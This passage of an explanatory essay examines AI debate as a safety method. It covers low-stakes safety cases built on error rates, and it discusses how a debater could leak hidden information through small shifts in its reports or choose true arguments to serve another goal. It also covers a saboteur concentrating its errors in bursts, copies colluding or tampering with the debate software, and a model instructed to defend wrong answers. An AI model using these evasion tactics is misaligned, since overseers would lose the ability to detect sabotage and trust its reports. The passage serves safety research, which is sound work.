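A model might behave well only while it believes it is in training, or it might meet questions unlike any it has seen. The proposed remedy is to keep training the model while the company uses it. Every answer and action goes to debate, and developers regularly retrain the model with the same reward.

Developers check the final research paper more strictly. They train a version of the model to look for untrue claims in the paper, hold several debates about it, and use it only if it passes them all. If one debate catches a false paper 70% of the time, three independent debates catch it 97% of the time. But if the judge is prone to a mistake that the paper triggers, she may make it in all three. Requiring a paper to pass every debate also means rejecting more good ones. A sound paper that passes each debate 95% of the time passes all three only 86% of the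 time.

Retraining corrects an error only after it has happened, so this part of the argument holds only if the company can tolerate the errors that occur in the meantime.

### A 1% error rate over 10,000 decisions

An agent with a 1% error rate makes about 100 wrong decisions in 10,000. If each one wastes €500 of computing time, a company using it loses €50,000, which it may find acceptable. But if any error could cause a disaster, the same agent is useless. If errors are independent, the chance that it makes none in 10,000 decisions is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

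To have a 95% chance of making no errors, the agent would need an error rate of at most about one in 195,000 decisions. Testing could hardly establish a rate that low. To be 95% confident of it, the developer would need to test the agent on about 580,000 decisions with known answers, and the agent would have to get every one right.

Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if a few decisions can do only a little damage. Let ρ be the most damage one decision can do, k the number of decisions between retraining sessions, T the total number of decisions and ε the error rate that remains after training. They suggest that, up to a constant factor, total damage stays below ρk√T + ρεT. The first term accounts for damage done while the system adapts to new situations, and the second for damage from errors that training never removes. With 100 times as many decisions, the first term grows tenfold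 and the second a hundredfold, so the remaining error rate matters most over a long deployment.

To show that a research setting is low-stakes, the developer treats every error as if it were a deliberate step towards sabotage. The developer then estimates how many wrong actions a successful sabotage would take, and shows that the agent is very unlikely to take that many before the next reset. Suppose a run has 200 actions and sabotage needs ten wrong ones. With a 1% error rate and independent errors, the agent would take at least ten wrong actions in about one run in 25,000.

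This argument depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. An agent could take ten wrong actions in every fifth run and none in the others, and its average error rate would still be 1%. A saboteur would concentrate its errors this way, so the developer needs a limit on errors within each run, or good evidence that the debates would catch a sudden burst. Buhl and colleagues also point out that continued training might make the agent capable enough to succeed with fewer wrong actions, and that copies of one model might follow the same plan in separate runs without communicating.

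The sketch by Buhl and colleagues covers only false research papers in detail. It would need similar arguments to cover malicious code and an escape from the data centre. For high-stakes settings, they have only tentative ideas, such as debating several possible actions before the agent takes one. They also hope that human judges make fewer mistakes about the most serious harms, so that most remaining errors would be minor.

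### True arguments that serve another purpose

A debater that never says anything false can still choose which true things to say. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Several true arguments might prove that it is. A debater that also wants the judge to believe the owner neglected maintenance can choose the evidence that points towards neglect. The judge then reaches the right verdict about the bridge, but also forms an opinion about who is to blame, which nobody debated.

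A choice among correct answers can convey information even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a long list contains four correct entries, three in one half and one in the other. A program asked for any correct entry searches at random and returns the first one it finds. Someone who sees that entry and guesses that the half it came from contains three of the four will be right 75% of the time.

Holland and colleagues analyse the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports, at each step, the probability of a particular human judgement. The judge rejects a disputed report only if it is off by at least 1/(4d), where d is about 150 times K, the number that limits how much errors can add up. Alice can signal the answer to some hidden question by shifting every report slightly up for "yes" or down for "no". Shifts smaller than 1/(16d) barely affect her chance of winning.

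With K = 1, these limits are about 0.17 and 0.04 percentage points. The information in the transcript grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, up to the full answer. With a shift of 0.04 points, this lower bound reaches the scale of the full answer only after several million steps, so the theorem guarantees only a very slow leak. The proof does not cover ordinary debates, where a debater chooses whole arguments and a single choice may reveal much more.

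As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge a steady shift in Alice's reports as well as a single bad report. The judge then averages the gaps between Alice's reports and the human verdicts over the last W steps. Random errors tend to cancel out, so the judge can detect a steady shift of 1/(d√W). Alice still wins at least 60% of the time if she defends a true claim without shifting her reports, but at most once in 150 debates if her shifts reach this size.

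This check catches none of the shifts that were previously safe for Alice unless the window is longer than 256 steps. A window of 1,024 steps catches those in the upper half of that range of sizes. The judge must examine every step in the window, which takes much of the time that debate was supposed to save. Alice could still make smaller shifts. She could also alternate upward and downward shifts in a recognisable pattern, which would keep the average near zero.

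*Unexploitable search*, an earlier post by UK AISI researchers, raises the same problem for research advice. A model might always give sound advice about experiments but never mention something important that the researchers have overlooked. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau adds that a model could gradually prepare a company's code for later attacks. A judge who evaluates one answer at a time would find nothing wrong.

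The post proposes a game that makes the choice among good answers less predictable. Bob secretly forbids a type of answer before Alice answers. He wins if her answer is of that type and he can give an equally good one that isn't. Alice does best by varying her answers, which makes it hard for her to pursue one hidden goal across many questions.

A commenter objected that Bob could just as easily forbid harmless answers, which would push Alice towards harmful ones about half the time. A co-author of the post replied that most types of answer Bob might forbid have nothing to do with safety, and that in low-stakes settings it is enough to stop harmful choices from adding up. He doubted that the assumptions would hold where a single harmful answer is a disaster. The commenter preferred to penalise a model for departing from what a capable person would do, but this becomes difficult once no available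 person can do the work.

### Shared ignorance and shared blind spots

A debate can bring out only what a debater knows or the judge can look up. Suppose the earnings records in the job-training study leave out income from self-employment. Both debaters might argue honestly from the records and the official might calculate her averages correctly, yet the conclusion about the course could be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that checking that a source contains a figure does not establish that the figure is right. Rewarding debaters for admitting ignorance helps only if one of them notices that something is missing.

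Self-play makes the debaters equally strong, but two copies of a model are also likely to overlook the same things. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activity from earlier turns. This should make deliberate lies easy to discover, but it would not expose a false claim that both debaters believe.

Suppose the author and the critic each miss a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time. Both will miss it 9% of the time if their misses are independent, and 30% of the time if they have exactly the same blind spots. In general, if each misses the flaw with probability p and their misses have correlation r, the chance that both miss it is p² + r × p(1 − p). In this example, a correlation of 0.25 gives about 14%.

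That correlation is realistic. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that the errors of models judging the same claims had a correlation of 0.25, and that pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims. Combining models from different families lowered the correlation but did not eliminate the shared errors. Developers can catch some of these errors without knowing the right answers by asking models about both a claim and its opposite. If two models accept both, they have certainly made the same mistake.

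Further discussion may not make a verdict much more accurate. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three models discussed questions and then voted. They were only slightly more accurate than when they voted immediately, and they agreed unanimously on wrong answers more often. The models were not rewarded for disagreeing. An opponent with that incentive might do better, but it could still miss flaws.

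### Cooperation between the debaters

Debaters might also cooperate on purpose. Irving and colleagues made the game zero-sum partly so that no deal could benefit both debaters. The researchers considered rewarding both for honesty, but nobody can measure honesty directly, and the two could earn the reward by telling lies that fit together. Debaters would also gain nothing by taking turns winning across many debates, since each would still win only half the time.

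This reasoning assumes that each debater wants to win. If both copies wanted a piece of malicious code to pass review, the critic might lose on purpose. Doing so would give up reward, so the exploration guarantee would have to rule this out too. A very capable debater might also tamper with the software that runs the debates so that both sides always win. Irving and colleagues reply that its opponent could win by reporting the attempt, but they remain uneasy because this protection fails if the opponent joins in. They also expect developers to need other safety methods alongside debate.

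### Questioning a single model

Most people who use an AI system have no second system to argue against it, so they have to find flaws through their own questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets out what they can conclude from that questioning. In its main example, a model produces a conference schedule, along with a claim that the schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. She then repeatedly picks a requirement at random and checks it against the records.

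If the schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, each random check has a 1% chance of landing on it, whatever the model says. If she does 90% of her checks correctly, each check has at least a 0.9% chance of catching the conflict. She would need the schedule to pass 332 checks to limit the risk of accepting a bad one to 5%. More checks also make her more likely to reject a good schedule by mistake. If she wrongly failed 1% of correct entries, a perfect schedule would pass all 332 checks less than 4% of the time.

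She would do better to go through the whole list twice. In a debate, an opponent that had found the conflict could name it, and she would need to check only one entry. An advantage of random checks is that they don't depend on any AI system's honesty.

Random checks work much better when an error would show up in many of the possible checks. For example, one random test of matrix multiplication exposes a wrong result at least half the time, so a wrong result has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five independent tests.

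An exchange of plausible arguments does not guarantee that the accepted answer is correct. In simulations, the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of a person. When Sonnet was instructed to defend wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers, or 9.1% when Sonnet also knew that its questioner was a smaller model. On a harder exam, where Sonnet had no instructions to deceive, Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers without revision and only 25.0% of its right ones, so Haiku's approval was no sign that an answer was correct. The simulations do not measure how well a person would do.

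### Questions of value

The schedule either has a conflict or does not. Buhl and colleagues restrict their research agent to questions without value judgements, and the work on deliberation also excludes contested judgements.

Suppose a better study shows that the course does raise earnings by €1,250 a year, but mostly for people who would have found a job anyway. One debater argues that the employment office should fund whatever raises total earnings most. The other argues that it should help the people who are worst off. Both may have every fact right, and the verdict will depend on which principle the judge holds. If developers train the agent on one official's verdicts, it will learn to appeal to her priorities, even if the public does not share them.

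The office can avoid part of the problem by splitting the question in two. Debate could help establish what the course costs and who gains from it, and the people accountable for the budget could then decide how to weigh those gains. The two parts can't be fully separated, because someone still has to choose which facts are worth debating.

Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that someone could believe debate works for telling a cat from a dog but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They were unsure whether arguments can move people away from mistaken moral feelings. They suggested testing, on a subject where people's unaided answers tend to be biased, whether a second or third statement reduces the bias. Such an experiment could show whether debate corrects known biases, but it could not settle a disagreement between people who have heard all the arguments and still want different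 things.
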